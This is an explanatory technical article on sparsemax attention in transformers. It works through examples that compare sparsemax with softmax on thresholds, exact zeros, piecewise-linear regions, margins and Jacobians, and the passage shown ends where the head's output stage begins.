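# Sparsemax attention: exact zeros, piecewise linearity, and what they change for verification and interpretation

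## Attention heads, scores and the softmax

Sparsemax attention is a variant of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information from one position in a text to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. At each position, an attention head assigns a weight to every token (a word or piece of a word) available to it and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. In the standard design, a function called the softmax converts the head's scores for the tokens into weights, and every token gets a positive weight. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proposed a replacement that projects the scores onto the set of possible weightings, so that low-scoring tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

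Sparsemax appeals to people who want to prove bounds on a model's output over a set of inputs, because it avoids exponentials, and to people who study what a head does, because its exact zeros would let them say that the head completely ignores a token. How much either group gains depends on the rest of the head, which sparsemax doesn't change.

### One head, step by step

A text of n tokens reaches a head as n vectors x_1, …, x_n, each a list of d numbers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still use in experiments, has d = 768 and 12 layers of 12 heads each. Before a vector reaches a head, earlier layers have added their results to it, and in GPT-2 a normalisation step has rescaled it. The head then does the following for the token at position i.

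1. It multiplies x_i by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, q = W_Q x_i. The query has d_k numbers, 64 in GPT-2 small.
2. It multiplies each token vector x_j by two more learned matrices to get a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by √d_k. The result is the attention score z_j = q·k_j / √d_k.
4. It normalises the scores into attention weights p_1, …, p_n that are non-negative and sum to 1.
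5. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights, r = Σ_j p_j v_j, multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix W_O, and adds the result to the vector at position i.

The weights for all positions i on one input make up the head's attention pattern. In a language model that predicts the next token, a head must not attend to later tokens, so Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of those tokens to minus infinity before step 4.

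Dividing by √d_k keeps the variance of the scores at 1 when the entries of q and k_j are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the division, the scores have variance d_k, so with 64 entries their standard deviation is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish, which would stall training.

The rest of this section uses an example with three tokens, A, B and C, whose scores are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.528, 0.354 and 0.118. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 2, 4 and 10, the weighted sum is about 3.65.

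### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four matrices never act alone. Write the score out in terms of the token vectors and W_Q and W_K appear only as a product:

z_j = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d_k

The same goes for W_V and W_O. Since the weights are plain numbers, the head's output is

Σ_j p_j (W_O W_V) x_j

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, based a method for reverse-engineering transformers on this rewriting. The first product, W_Qᵀ W_K, is the query-key matrix, which determines the score between any two token vectors and so where the head attends. The second, W_O W_V, is the output-value matrix, which determines what an attended token adds to the vector at position i. Both are d by d, but neither has rank above the head's inner dimension, so in GPT-2 small each is a 768 by 768 matrix of rank at most 64. Multiplying by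 the full products wastes computation when running a model, but they are better for analysis because individual queries and keys are partly arbitrary, in that rotating all of them together changes no score. Heads may also have bias terms, which are constants added to the queries, keys and values. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, fits these into the same formulas by appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to every token vector.

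Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that the two matrices can be studied separately. Suppose we run a model that consists only of attention layers, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. If we ignore the rescaling step, the outputs of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so everything nonlinear about the model is in how it computes its patterns. Heads within a layer also work independently, and their outputs are added together.

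Because the query-key and output-value matrices act separately, a head can promote wrong continuations along with right ones. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from the current token to an earlier one and raise the probability of certain next tokens. Suppose a single head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key matrix lets "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the output-value matrix lets "keep" promote "mind" and "bay". But the tokens that "keep" promotes do not depend on which token attended to it, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues regularly saw errors of this type in trained heads.

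### The simplex, the softmax and its temperature

The possible weightings of n tokens form the probability simplex, the set of vectors with n non-negative entries that sum to 1. The simplex is a line segment for two tokens and a triangle for three. One token has all the weight at a corner of the triangle, two tokens share it along an edge, and all three have some in the interior.

The softmax maps any list of scores to a point of the simplex:

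p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every p_j is positive and the softmax reaches only the interior of the simplex. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) states that a softmax weight cannot be exactly 0 unless a mask removes the token, or exactly 1 unless there is only one token. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, p_j / p_k = exp(z_j − z_k), so adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. A token that scores 10 below another gets about 1/22,000 of its weight.

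Tiny weights add up, though. If one token scores 5 above each of 1,000 others, it gets about 13 per cent of the weight. Each of the others gets less than a tenth of a per cent, but together they get 87 per cent. *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) cites this spreading of weight over irrelevant tokens in long inputs as a reason to use maps that can produce zeros.

One can sharpen the softmax by dividing all scores by a number T, the temperature, before taking exponentials. For the three tokens above:

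| Temperature T | A (score 1.0) | B (score 0.6) | C (score −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.386 | 0.349 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.354 | 0.118 |
| 0.25 | 0.830 | 0.168 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0000003 |

High temperatures make the weights more equal and low ones concentrate them on the top score, but no positive temperature produces a zero. Dividing by √d_k already sets a temperature within the head, and training can override it, since making W_Q ten times as large has the same effect as T = 0.1.

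As T → 0, the softmax becomes hard attention, where only the top score counts. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) distinguishes two versions: unique hard attention gives all the weight to the leftmost token with the highest score, and average hard attention shares it equally among all tokens tied for the highest. The softmax limit is the average version. Theorists like hard attention because it makes discrete tasks, such as matching parentheses, easier to build into a transformer by hand. It is awkward to train because small changes in the scores leave the weights unchanged until two tokens swap places at the top, when all the weight jumps, so the gradient doesn't show how to improve the scores. Hard attention also ignores the gap between the top two scores, so B gets no weight whether it scores 0.6 or 0.99.

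A softmax head gets closer to hard attention as the gap γ between the best score and the rest grows. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) shows that the two sets of weights differ by at most 2n·exp(−γ), summed over all n tokens. With 1,000 tokens and a gap of 10, that is about 0.09. The paper also notes that if the scaled gap is large enough, the computer rounds the exponential to zero, and softmax then coincides exactly with average hard attention. Softmax patterns can therefore contain exact zeros in practice, but these come from rounding in the number format and appear only at extreme gaps.

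### Why not simply cut the small weights?

Setting every softmax weight below some cutoff to zero after training gives a different function from the one that training produced. Martins and Astudillo describe such truncation as common practice where people need sparse probabilities.

Deleting C from the example leaves A and B to share the full weight, so their weights rise to 0.599 and 0.401, and the output falls from 3.65 to 2.80. *SpargeAttention2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits this error into two parts, the contribution that the cut drops and the inflation of the weights that remain. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact formula for the total error when only the k highest scores are kept. The output moves by the deleted weight times the difference between the average value of the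 deleted tokens and that of the kept ones. Here that is 0.118 × (10 − 2.80), or 0.85. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the attention weights alone whether a cut is harmless, because the error depends just as much on the values. In the case of the 1,000 low-scoring tokens, a cutoff at 0.1 per cent would delete 87 per cent of the weight, although no single deleted weight looks important.

The damage is sometimes provably small. When attention keeps 32 of 10,000 tokens, the bound of Tzachristas and colleagues guarantees that the deleted weight stays below one part in 10,000 once the score gap at the cut is about 15. That gap is demanding, and it has to hold for every query in every head. Later layers also receive vectors that did not occur in training. *SSA* (2025) describes this mismatch as a shift in the model's output distribution, which occurs whenever a model trained with full attention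 runs with sparse attention. If the shift is large enough, the model does worse than one trained with sparse attention from the start.

Training with the cutoff in place helps. *BLASST* (2025) also applies its cutoff during fine-tuning, to encourage the model to concentrate what matters in the part that is kept. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such an adaptation in a diffusion model, which generates images or video. With the same 40 per cent of the attention weights deleted, the relative error in the output fell from 0.49 before sparse fine-tuning to 0.41 after it, though that error is still large. Sparsemax involves no second function, because the one the model trains with already produces the zeros.

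### The other "sparse attention"

Most papers with "sparse attention" in the title are about reducing computation, not about sparsemax. A head compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text length, and these methods skip most of them. Some designs fix in advance which pairs to compute, for instance a sliding window of neighbours plus a few tokens that every token may attend to. Others choose as they run, keeping the k highest scores or whole blocks of tokens that look promising. These methods work well for their purpose. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a block-selecting model whose training loss over 3 trillion tokens was nearly indistinguishable from that of a full-attention counterpart, and Zhang and colleagues report video generation with 95 per cent of the attention entries skipped and attention running 16.2 times as fast.

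The zeros in those systems typically come from a selection rule that decides which tokens take part, often from a quick estimate of the scores. An ordinary softmax then gives every selected token a positive weight. A zero may mean only that the system never computed the score. A plain sparsemax head instead computes all the scores and derives the zeros from them. The number of zeros varies from query to query, whereas top-k selection always keeps k tokens. The two lines of work overlap. Gonçalves and colleagues write GPU code for entmax, a family of maps that runs from the softmax to sparsemax, and their code skips blocks in which all the weights turn out to be zero. From here on, "sparse" refers to exact zeros that the normalising map itself produces.

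### Piecewise linear and bilinear

A function is piecewise linear if its domain can be split into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, on each of which the function is linear plus a constant. The standard example is the ReLU, max(0, x), which is 0 for negative x and x otherwise. Vaswani and colleagues used it in the feed-forward layers between attention layers, though GPT-2 uses a similar but smooth function there. The softmax is not piecewise linear, because the exponential function is curved everywhere.

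A bilinear term is a product of two quantities that both vary, such as xy. If y is fixed at 3, the term is the linear function 3x. If both vary, the term is curved. Along the line x = y, for example, it equals x², which no finite set of linear pieces can reproduce exactly.

An attention head multiplies two input-dependent quantities in two places. It computes each score as a sum of products of query and key entries, with 64 products per score in GPT-2 small, and it later multiplies each attention weight by a value vector. Replacing the softmax changes only the step between these, which turns scores into weights.

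## How sparsemax turns scores into exact zeros

A query's scores and its weights are both lists of n numbers, so both are points in the same n-dimensional space. The weights have to lie on the probability simplex, while the scores can lie anywhere. Martins and Astudillo define sparsemax as the point of the simplex closest to the scores:

sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex with the smallest (p_1 − z_1)² + … + (p_n − z_n)²

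Sparsemax returns the Euclidean projection of the score vector z onto the simplex, which is the point of the simplex closest to z. With three tokens, the simplex is a triangle. If the perpendicular from z to the triangle's plane lands inside the triangle, all three tokens get positive weight. If it lands outside, the closest point of the triangle is on an edge or at a corner, and at least one weight is exactly zero.

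For four tokens with scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5, sparsemax gives weights of 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0, whereas softmax gives about 0.43, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.08. The squared distance from the scores is 0.945 for the sparsemax weights, 1.283 for the softmax weights, and 1.19 when all the weight is on the first token.

The zeros come from the rule that weights can't be negative. Without it, we would get the closest vector that sums to 1 by subtracting the same amount from every score. The four scores sum to 1.9, so the amount would be 0.9/4 = 0.225, and the results would be 0.975, 0.675, 0.075 and −0.725. The last is negative, so we set it to zero and repeat the subtraction with the other three tokens, which gives 0.733, 0.433 and −0.167. Setting the third token to zero as well and repeating with two tokens gives 0.65 and 0.35. This is essentially Michelot's algorithm of 1986, one of several for this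 problem that Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang list in *Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013).

### One threshold for all tokens

In that calculation both surviving tokens ended up 0.55 below their scores. The closest point always has this form, which we can derive from the conditions for a minimum under constraints (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions). Minimise half the squared distance, and attach a multiplier to each constraint: τ to the requirement that the weights sum to 1, and μ_j to the requirement that p_j is not negative. At the minimum, every token j satisfies

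p_j = z_j − τ + μ_j and μ_j p_j = 0

with p_j ≥ 0, μ_j ≥ 0 and weights that sum to 1. Because the squared distance is strictly convex and the simplex is convex, only one p satisfies all of this, and it is the closest point.

If p_j is positive, then μ_j must be zero, so p_j = z_j − τ. If p_j is zero, then μ_j = τ − z_j, and since μ_j can't be negative, z_j is at most τ. One formula covers both cases:

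p_j = max(z_j − τ, 0)

The number τ is the threshold. It is the same for all tokens that one query scores, but it differs from query to query.

There is also a more intuitive way to see why the tokens with weight must all lose the same amount. Suppose we move a small amount ε of weight from token a to token b. Half the squared distance then changes by

ε[(z_a − p_a) − (z_b − p_b)] + ε²

Moving a small enough amount of weight from token a to token b brings p closer to z if z_b − p_b is larger than z_a − p_a. At the closest point no such move exists, so score minus weight must be equal for all tokens with positive weight. In the example it is 0.55 for the first two tokens. The third token has zero weight, so its difference is its whole score, 0.3. Because this is less than 0.55, moving weight to it from either of the first two would increase the distance.

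To see that there is only one possible τ, consider the total weight that a trial threshold t would hand out:

f(t) = Σ_j max(z_j − t, 0)

As t rises to the top score, this total falls continuously to zero, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of t. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang describe this as a rigid shift, in which all the scores slide along a number line by the same amount until those to the right of zero sum to 1.

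If k tokens are in the support (the set of tokens with positive weight), then their scores minus kτ must sum to 1. Hence

τ = (sum of the scores in the support − 1) / k

In the example, τ = (1.2 + 0.9 − 1)/2 = 0.55. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), which tries sparse maps in a model that links images and text, calls τ the shifted mean of the top scores. It equals the mean of the top k scores minus 1/k, which here is 1.05 − 1/2.

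The top token's weight is its score minus τ. That weight is at most 1, and since it is the largest of n weights that sum to 1, it is at least 1/n. So τ lies between the top score minus 1 and the top score minus 1/n. Any token scoring 1 or more below the top therefore gets zero, however long the text is. In the example, this shows that the fourth token gets zero, since it scores 1.7 below the top, but it doesn't determine whether the third does, since it scores only 0.9 below.

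### Computing the threshold by sorting

The formula for τ requires the support, which itself depends on τ. Sorting the scores resolves this circularity, because the support always consists of the highest-scoring tokens, so there are only n candidates to check. Martins and Astudillo give the following algorithm.

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, z_(1) ≥ z_(2) ≥ … ≥ z_(n).
2. For each k, compute the candidate τ_k = (z_(1) + … + z_(k) − 1)/k, the threshold that would be right if the support had k tokens.
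3. Find the largest k for which z_(k) is above τ_k, and take that τ_k as τ.
4. Subtract τ from every score and replace negative results with zero.

| k | Score z_(k) | Sum of top k | Candidate τ_k | Is z_(k) above τ_k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.200 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.550 | yes |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.467 | no |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 0.225 | no |

Once the check in the last column fails, it fails in every row below. Each new candidate is a weighted average of the previous candidate and the new score, τ_{k+1} = (k τ_k + z_(k+1))/(k + 1). If the new score is at or below the previous candidate, it is also at or below their average. The scores after it are no higher, so they fail in the same way. A program can therefore stop at the first failure and still find the exact support.

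This method is older than sparsemax. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang take the pseudocode from Duchi and colleagues (2008) and cite Brucker (1984) and Pardalos and Kovoor (1990) for solutions to more general problems. Martins and Astudillo took the projection as known. They added its use in place of the softmax in a neural network and the derivatives needed to train through it.

### A test for one token

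We can also tell whether a particular token gets weight without computing τ. The total f(t) falls as t rises, and it equals 1 at t = τ. So a score z_i is above τ exactly when f(z_i) is below 1. Written out, token i has positive weight exactly when

Σ_j max(z_j − z_i, 0) < 1

Only tokens that score higher than token i contribute to the sum, and each contributes its lead over token i. A token therefore gets weight if the combined lead of the tokens above it is less than 1. For the four tokens:

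- The first token has nothing above it, so its sum is 0 and it gets weight.
- The second has one token 0.3 above it, so it gets weight too.
- The third trails the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.6. The sum is 1.5, so its weight is zero.
- For the fourth, the leads are 1.7, 1.4 and 0.8. They sum to 3.9, and its weight is zero.

Whether a token gets zero weight depends on the whole list of scores, so no fixed score guarantees a zero. The third token trails the top by only 0.9 and would get a weight of 0.05 if the second token were absent. Several tokens with small leads can exclude another token just as well as one token with a large lead. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves that if k tokens tie for the top score, a gap of 1/k between them and the rest is enough for them to share all the weight. So a token 0.3 below the top gets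 weight if one token is at the top, but not if four are.

The same test lets an algorithm avoid sorting, which takes time proportional to n log n. The algorithm picks a score at random and applies the test to it. If the token passes, it and every higher-scoring token are in the support, so the algorithm adds up their scores and continues with the lower-scoring tokens. If the token fails, the algorithm discards it and every lower-scoring token. Each round tends to remove a good share of the remaining tokens. Duchi and colleagues published an algorithm of this kind, and *Hardware Based Projection onto The Parity Polytope and Probability Simplex* (2016) gives its running time as linear in n on average but quadratic in the worst case. Martins and Astudillo point to selection algorithms that are always linear.

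On graphics processors, sorting is slow and hard to merge with the steps around it. Gonçalves and colleagues instead search for τ numerically. Since τ is at most 1 below the top score, they divide that range into a few equal bins and count the scores in each. This gives an estimate that is below τ by less than one bin width, and one or two more steps are typically enough to finish the search.

### Adding tokens below the threshold

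Suppose we add a fifth token with a score of 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.55, so the new token adds max(0.5 − 0.55, 0) = 0 to the total weight. The weights therefore still sum to 1 with the old threshold. Because only one threshold gives that sum, τ stays at 0.55 and the four old weights don't change. The same holds for any number of new tokens that each score at or below τ.

With softmax, every new token lowers the weight of all the others. Adding one token with a score of 0.5 lowers the first token's weight from 0.43 to 0.35, and adding 1,000 of them lowers it to 0.002. With sparsemax, the first token's weight stays at 0.65 in both cases.

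A new token above the threshold does change the weights. One that scores 0.7 raises τ to 0.6, and the weights of the three tokens in the support become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new token at 2.2 scores 1 higher than the old top token and gets all the weight. Vasylenko and colleagues show that a suitable score for the new token can reduce an existing token's weight by any amount, from nothing to all of it.

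To keep 90 per cent of the weight on one token while all the others tie below it, softmax needs a gap between the top score and the rest of about 9.1 with 1,000 tokens and about 16 with a million. Sparsemax gives that token all the weight once the gap is 1, at either length. A sparsemax head can still lose focus in a longer text if the additional tokens score near the top, because they then share the weight.

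Masking also works without any change, since a score of minus infinity is below any threshold.

### What carries over from the softmax

Martins and Astudillo list several properties that sparsemax shares with softmax. Adding the same constant to all scores raises τ by that constant and leaves the weights unchanged. Reordering the tokens reorders the weights in the same way. If all scores are equal, each of the n tokens gets weight 1/n. A token never gets less weight than one that scores lower.

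Unlike softmax, sparsemax exactly preserves the difference between the scores of two tokens in the support. The first two tokens of the example are 0.3 apart in both score and weight. Under softmax, the difference between two weights is at most half the difference between their scores. But sparsemax gives every token below the threshold a weight of zero, so the order of those tokens can't be recovered from the weights, even when their scores are very different, as with the third and fourth tokens.

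Sparsemax reaches average hard attention at a positive temperature, whereas softmax only approaches it as the temperature falls toward zero. If m tokens tie for the top score and the next score is γ lower, the tied tokens' combined lead over the next token is mγ. Dividing all scores by the temperature T changes this lead to mγ/T, which is at least 1 when T ≤ mγ, so sparsemax then gives every lower-scoring token a weight of exactly 0. In the example, m is 1 and γ is 0.3, so at T = 0.3 sparsemax gives the first token a weight of exactly 1, while softmax gives it 0.70.

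In *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018) object to invariance to added constants. Sparsemax gives the weights (0, 1) both for the scores (0, 1) and for (100, 101), and they argue that the second pair should get nearly equal weights. A map that is unaffected by multiplying all scores by a constant would avoid this, but they show that any such map is undefined when all scores are zero, and that its output can change arbitrarily fast as the scores change. The objection seems weak for attention heads, because a bias vector b on every key adds the same number, q·b, to all of a query's scores, and that number carries no information about which token is relevant.

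Unlike the softmax, sparsemax leaves any scores that already form a valid set of weights unchanged, because the closest point of the simplex to a point on it is that same point. Applying sparsemax twice therefore gives the same result as applying it once. Applying the softmax a second time would flatten the weights further, and applying it to the sparsemax output (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) would give about (0.36, 0.27, 0.19, 0.19).

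### Two tokens

With only two tokens, shift invariance lets us set one score to 0 and call the other t. If both tokens are in the support, τ is (t − 1)/2 and the first token's weight is t − τ = (t + 1)/2. This holds while t is between −1 and 1. Below −1 the first token gets 0, and above 1 it gets 1:

- weight = 0 if t < −1
- weight = (t + 1)/2 if −1 ≤ t ≤ 1
- weight = 1 if t > 1

This function is a hard sigmoid, a ramp with a flat stretch on either side. The softmax gives the ordinary sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1. Both give 0.5 at t = 0, where the ramp is twice as steep as the S-shaped curve. At t = 0.5 the sparsemax weight is 0.75 and the softmax weight is 0.62. At t = 1 the weights are 1 and 0.73.

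Laha and colleagues plot the two-token case with one score on each axis. The points where both tokens get weight form a diagonal band around the line z_1 = z_2, bounded by the lines where the scores differ by exactly 1. Outside the band, the token with the higher score gets all the weight, so the output is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

### The scale of the scores sets the number of zeros

Sparsemax doesn't always produce zeros. Every token gets a positive weight if the gaps between the lowest score and each of the others add up to less than 1. For the scores 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the gaps add up to 0.6, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

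Such a case can occur at any length. Vasylenko and colleagues consider a text in which one token scores 0.5 and all others score 0. The combined lead over each of the others is 0.5 regardless of the text's length, so no weight is zero. With 1,000 tokens, the top token gets a weight of just over 0.5 and each of the others gets 0.0005. If a second token with a score of 0.5 is added, the combined lead rises to exactly 1. The two top tokens then get a weight of 0.5 each, and the other 999 weights drop to zero.

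The support depends on the scale of the scores, because a token gets weight only when the combined lead over it is below 1. Dividing all scores by a temperature T divides every lead by T, so a token gets weight exactly when the combined lead over it in the original scores is below T. For the four tokens, the combined leads are 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 3.9, so the support grows from one token to two when T passes 0.3, to three when it passes 1.5 and to four when it passes 3.9.

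| Temperature T | Sparsemax weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.704, 0.259, 0.035, 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.650, 0.350, 0, 0 | 0.429, 0.318, 0.174, 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.533, 0.383, 0.083, 0 | 0.342, 0.294, 0.218, 0.146 |
| 4 | 0.431, 0.356, 0.206, 0.006 | 0.296, 0.274, 0.236, 0.193 |

Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, include this temperature in their version of sparsemax, which they derive as a maximum with a penalty on the squared weights. They leave the temperature at 1 in their experiments. Laha and colleagues subtract λ times the sum of the squared weights from the distance that sparsemax minimises, with λ below 1, and show that this is the same as dividing the scores by 1 − λ. When Martins and Astudillo predicted which labels apply to a document or image, they found it helpful to multiply the scores by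 a constant of at least 1 at test time to get more zeros.

In long texts, zeros are hard to avoid. Suppose 1,000 scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, which is roughly what dividing by √d_k aims for. The higher-scoring tokens then exceed an average token's score by a total of about 400, and only about 3 of the 1,000 tokens get any weight. That number rises to about 26 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and about 180 at 0.01. Even at 0.001, nearly a fifth of the weights are still zero. Vasylenko and colleagues warn that at a fixed temperature, a head may give weight to too few tokens as the text gets longer, because the spread between the highest and lowest of such random scores slowly grows.

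Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) point out in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* that the query and key matrices can learn to rescale the scores, making attention sparser or denser. So although the definition of sparsemax makes exact zeros possible, the number of zeros in a given head depends on what the head has learned and on the text it receives.

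## The piecewise-linear structure and where it ends

Sparsemax divides the space of score vectors into regions, one for each possible support (the set of tokens with positive weight). Within a region, every weight is a linear function of the scores plus a constant.

Write S for a set of tokens, |S| for their number and τ_S for the threshold that goes with S as the support, (sum of the scores in S − 1)/|S|. A score vector has support S exactly when

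- z_i > τ_S for every token i in S
- z_j ≤ τ_S for every token j outside S

If both conditions hold, τ_S gives weights that sum to 1, so it is the threshold. Each condition is a linear inequality in the scores, so the region is a polyhedron, a flat-faced shape that may extend to infinity.

The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 from the previous section give weight to the first two tokens. For that support, the four inequalities are:

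- z_2 − z_1 < 1, so that the first token gets weight
- z_1 − z_2 < 1, so that the second does
- z_1 + z_2 − 2z_3 ≥ 1, so that the third gets none
- z_1 + z_2 − 2z_4 ≥ 1, so that the fourth gets none

The weights throughout this region are p_1 = (1 + z_1 − z_2)/2, p_2 = (1 + z_2 − z_1)/2 and p_3 = p_4 = 0. The scores of the third and fourth tokens affect whether we are in the region, but they don't affect the weights within it.

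Any non-empty set of tokens S can be a support. If the tokens in S score 0 and all others score −1, the combined lead over each outside token is |S|, which meets the required minimum of 1. The scores of n tokens therefore divide into 2^n − 1 regions, one for each support. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (Farinhas, Aziz and colleagues, 2021) explains that the simplex has the same number of faces, counting its corners, its edges and the whole simplex. Sparsemax maps each region to the face with the same tokens.

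Sparsemax over three tokens has seven linear regions. We can draw them in a plane, because adding the same constant to all the scores doesn't change the weights. The middle region is a triangle where all three tokens get weight. A strip extends outwards from each side of the triangle, and two tokens share the weight in each strip. The remaining three regions are 120-degree wedges at the corners, where one token gets all the weight.

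The number of regions grows from 1,023 for 10 tokens to over a million for 20 and about 10^301 for 1,000. Each query has its own support, so in a head that can't attend to later tokens, the supports of all the queries in a 10-token text could combine in up to about 10^16 ways. A trained head may not be able to produce every support. For example, with 1,000 fixed keys of 64 numbers each, changing the query moves the 1,000 scores only within a 64-dimensional subspace.

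A map can produce exact zeros without being piecewise linear. The entmax maps between softmax and sparsemax produce zeros, but they raise the thresholded scores to a power other than 1, and Correia and colleagues note that this makes the pieces curved.

### How far the scores can move

The inequalities also tell us how much the scores can change before the support does. In the example, the third token is the closest to entering. If only its score changes, it can rise by 0.25, from 0.3 to the threshold of 0.55, and still get no weight. The other scores have more room:

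| Score that moves alone | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| First (1.2) | 0.5, then the third token enters | 0.7, where the second token drops out |
| Second (0.9) | 0.5, then the third token enters | 1.3, where the first token drops out |
| Third (0.3) | no limit | 0.25, then it enters |
| Fourth (−0.5) | no limit | 1.05, then it enters |

If all the scores can move at once, the margin is smaller, because the threshold can fall while the third score rises. Suppose each score moves by at most ε. The quantity z_1 + z_2 − 2z_3 is 1.5 and can fall by at most 4ε. It must stay at 1 or above, so ε can be as large as 0.125. At that limit, the first two scores are 1.075 and 0.775, and the threshold and the third score are both 0.425. The other three inequalities would allow an ε of at least 0.35.

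The same calculation works for any support S. A token j outside S stays out as long as ε is at most (τ − z_j)/2. A token i in S keeps some weight as long as ε is below |S| p_i / (2|S| − 2). If S has only one token, that token can't drop out before another one enters. The smallest of these limits is the support's margin.

If the query is fixed, the margin also bounds how far the keys can move without changing the support. Moving a key by a distance δ changes its score by at most δ times the length of the query, divided by √d_k. A query with 64 entries of typical size 1 has a length of about 8, which is also the value of √d_k, so the two cancel and each key in the example could move by about 0.125.

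When the scores cross a boundary, the weights change continuously but their slopes change abruptly. If the third score rises to 0.65, which is 0.1 past the threshold, the third token gets a weight of about 0.067 and the first two lose about 0.033 each.

### How fast the weights change

The Jacobian is the matrix of these slopes. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which weight i changes as score j changes. Inside a region, p_i = z_i − τ for the tokens in the support, and raising any one of their scores raises τ at a rate of 1/|S|. So the entry is 1 − 1/|S| if i = j, −1/|S| if i and j are different tokens in the support, and 0 if either is outside it. Let s be the vector with a 1 for each token in the support and a 0 for every other. Martins and Astudillo write the result as

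J = Diag(s) − ssᵀ/|S|

where Diag(s) is the matrix with s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. J depends only on which tokens are in the support, so it is constant on each region. On the boundaries between regions the slope depends on the direction of the change and J isn't defined, which is a minor matter for training because the boundaries have no volume.

Multiplying J by a vector of score changes erases the changes outside the support and subtracts the average from the changes inside it. Doing this a second time has no further effect, since nothing is left outside the support and the average inside is already zero. The algebra agrees. Because sᵀs = |S|,

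J² = Diag(s) − 2ssᵀ/|S| + ssᵀ/|S| = J

J is also symmetric, so it is an orthogonal projection. It projects onto the changes that sum to zero and involve only tokens in the support, a space of |S| − 1 dimensions.

The softmax Jacobian has a similar form, Diag(p) − ppᵀ, but with the weights in place of the zeros and ones. It therefore changes from point to point, and none of its entries is ever exactly zero when there are at least two tokens. If the first of the four scores rises by 0.1, the weights change as follows:

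| Map | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | +0.050 | −0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | +0.025 | −0.014 | −0.008 | −0.003 |

As a softmax weight approaches 1, it responds less and less to its score. A sparsemax weight responds at a constant rate while the support stays the same, and stops responding once the support shrinks to one token. With two tokens in the support, each weight changes at half the rate of its own score, whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01.

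If a map has Lipschitz constant L, its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. A projection never lengthens a vector, so the constant of sparsemax is at most 1 in every region. The same bound holds overall, because a straight line between two score vectors crosses finitely many regions and the weights are continuous along it. Two tokens in the support are enough to reach 1, because raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount moves the weights just as far. With a temperature T, the constant is 1/T, as Niculae and Blondel derive from the curvature of their penalty on the weights.

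The corresponding constant for the softmax is 1/2, though many papers have used 1, which is valid but loose. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves the bound of 1/2 for every ℓ_p distance, including Euclidean, and shows that no smaller constant works. In Euclidean distance with more than two tokens, the softmax approaches but never reaches this rate as two tokens come close to sharing all the weight equally. Sparsemax can reach an exact split of (1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0), where it changes at twice that rate.

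The gap is much wider than a factor of two when many scores each move a little. Ataei shows that the total change in the softmax weights, summed over all tokens, is at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score changes. If each score moves by at most ε, that total is at most ε for any number of tokens. Under sparsemax it can be |S| times ε. For example, if 100 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.01. If half of the scores then rise by 0.01 and the other half fall by 0.01, sparsemax doubles 50 of the weights to 0.02 and sets the other 50 to zero, a total change of 1. The softmax weights change by about 0.01 in total.

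So if we know each score only to within some error, we know much less about a broad sparsemax pattern than about the corresponding softmax pattern. For a narrow pattern, the reverse can be true. If one token's score is more than 1 above every other score, small changes in the scores don't affect the sparsemax weights but always affect the softmax weights.

### From the weights to the head's output

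The head multiplies queries by keys before sparsemax and attention weights by values after it, so the kind of function it computes depends on which of its inputs can vary.

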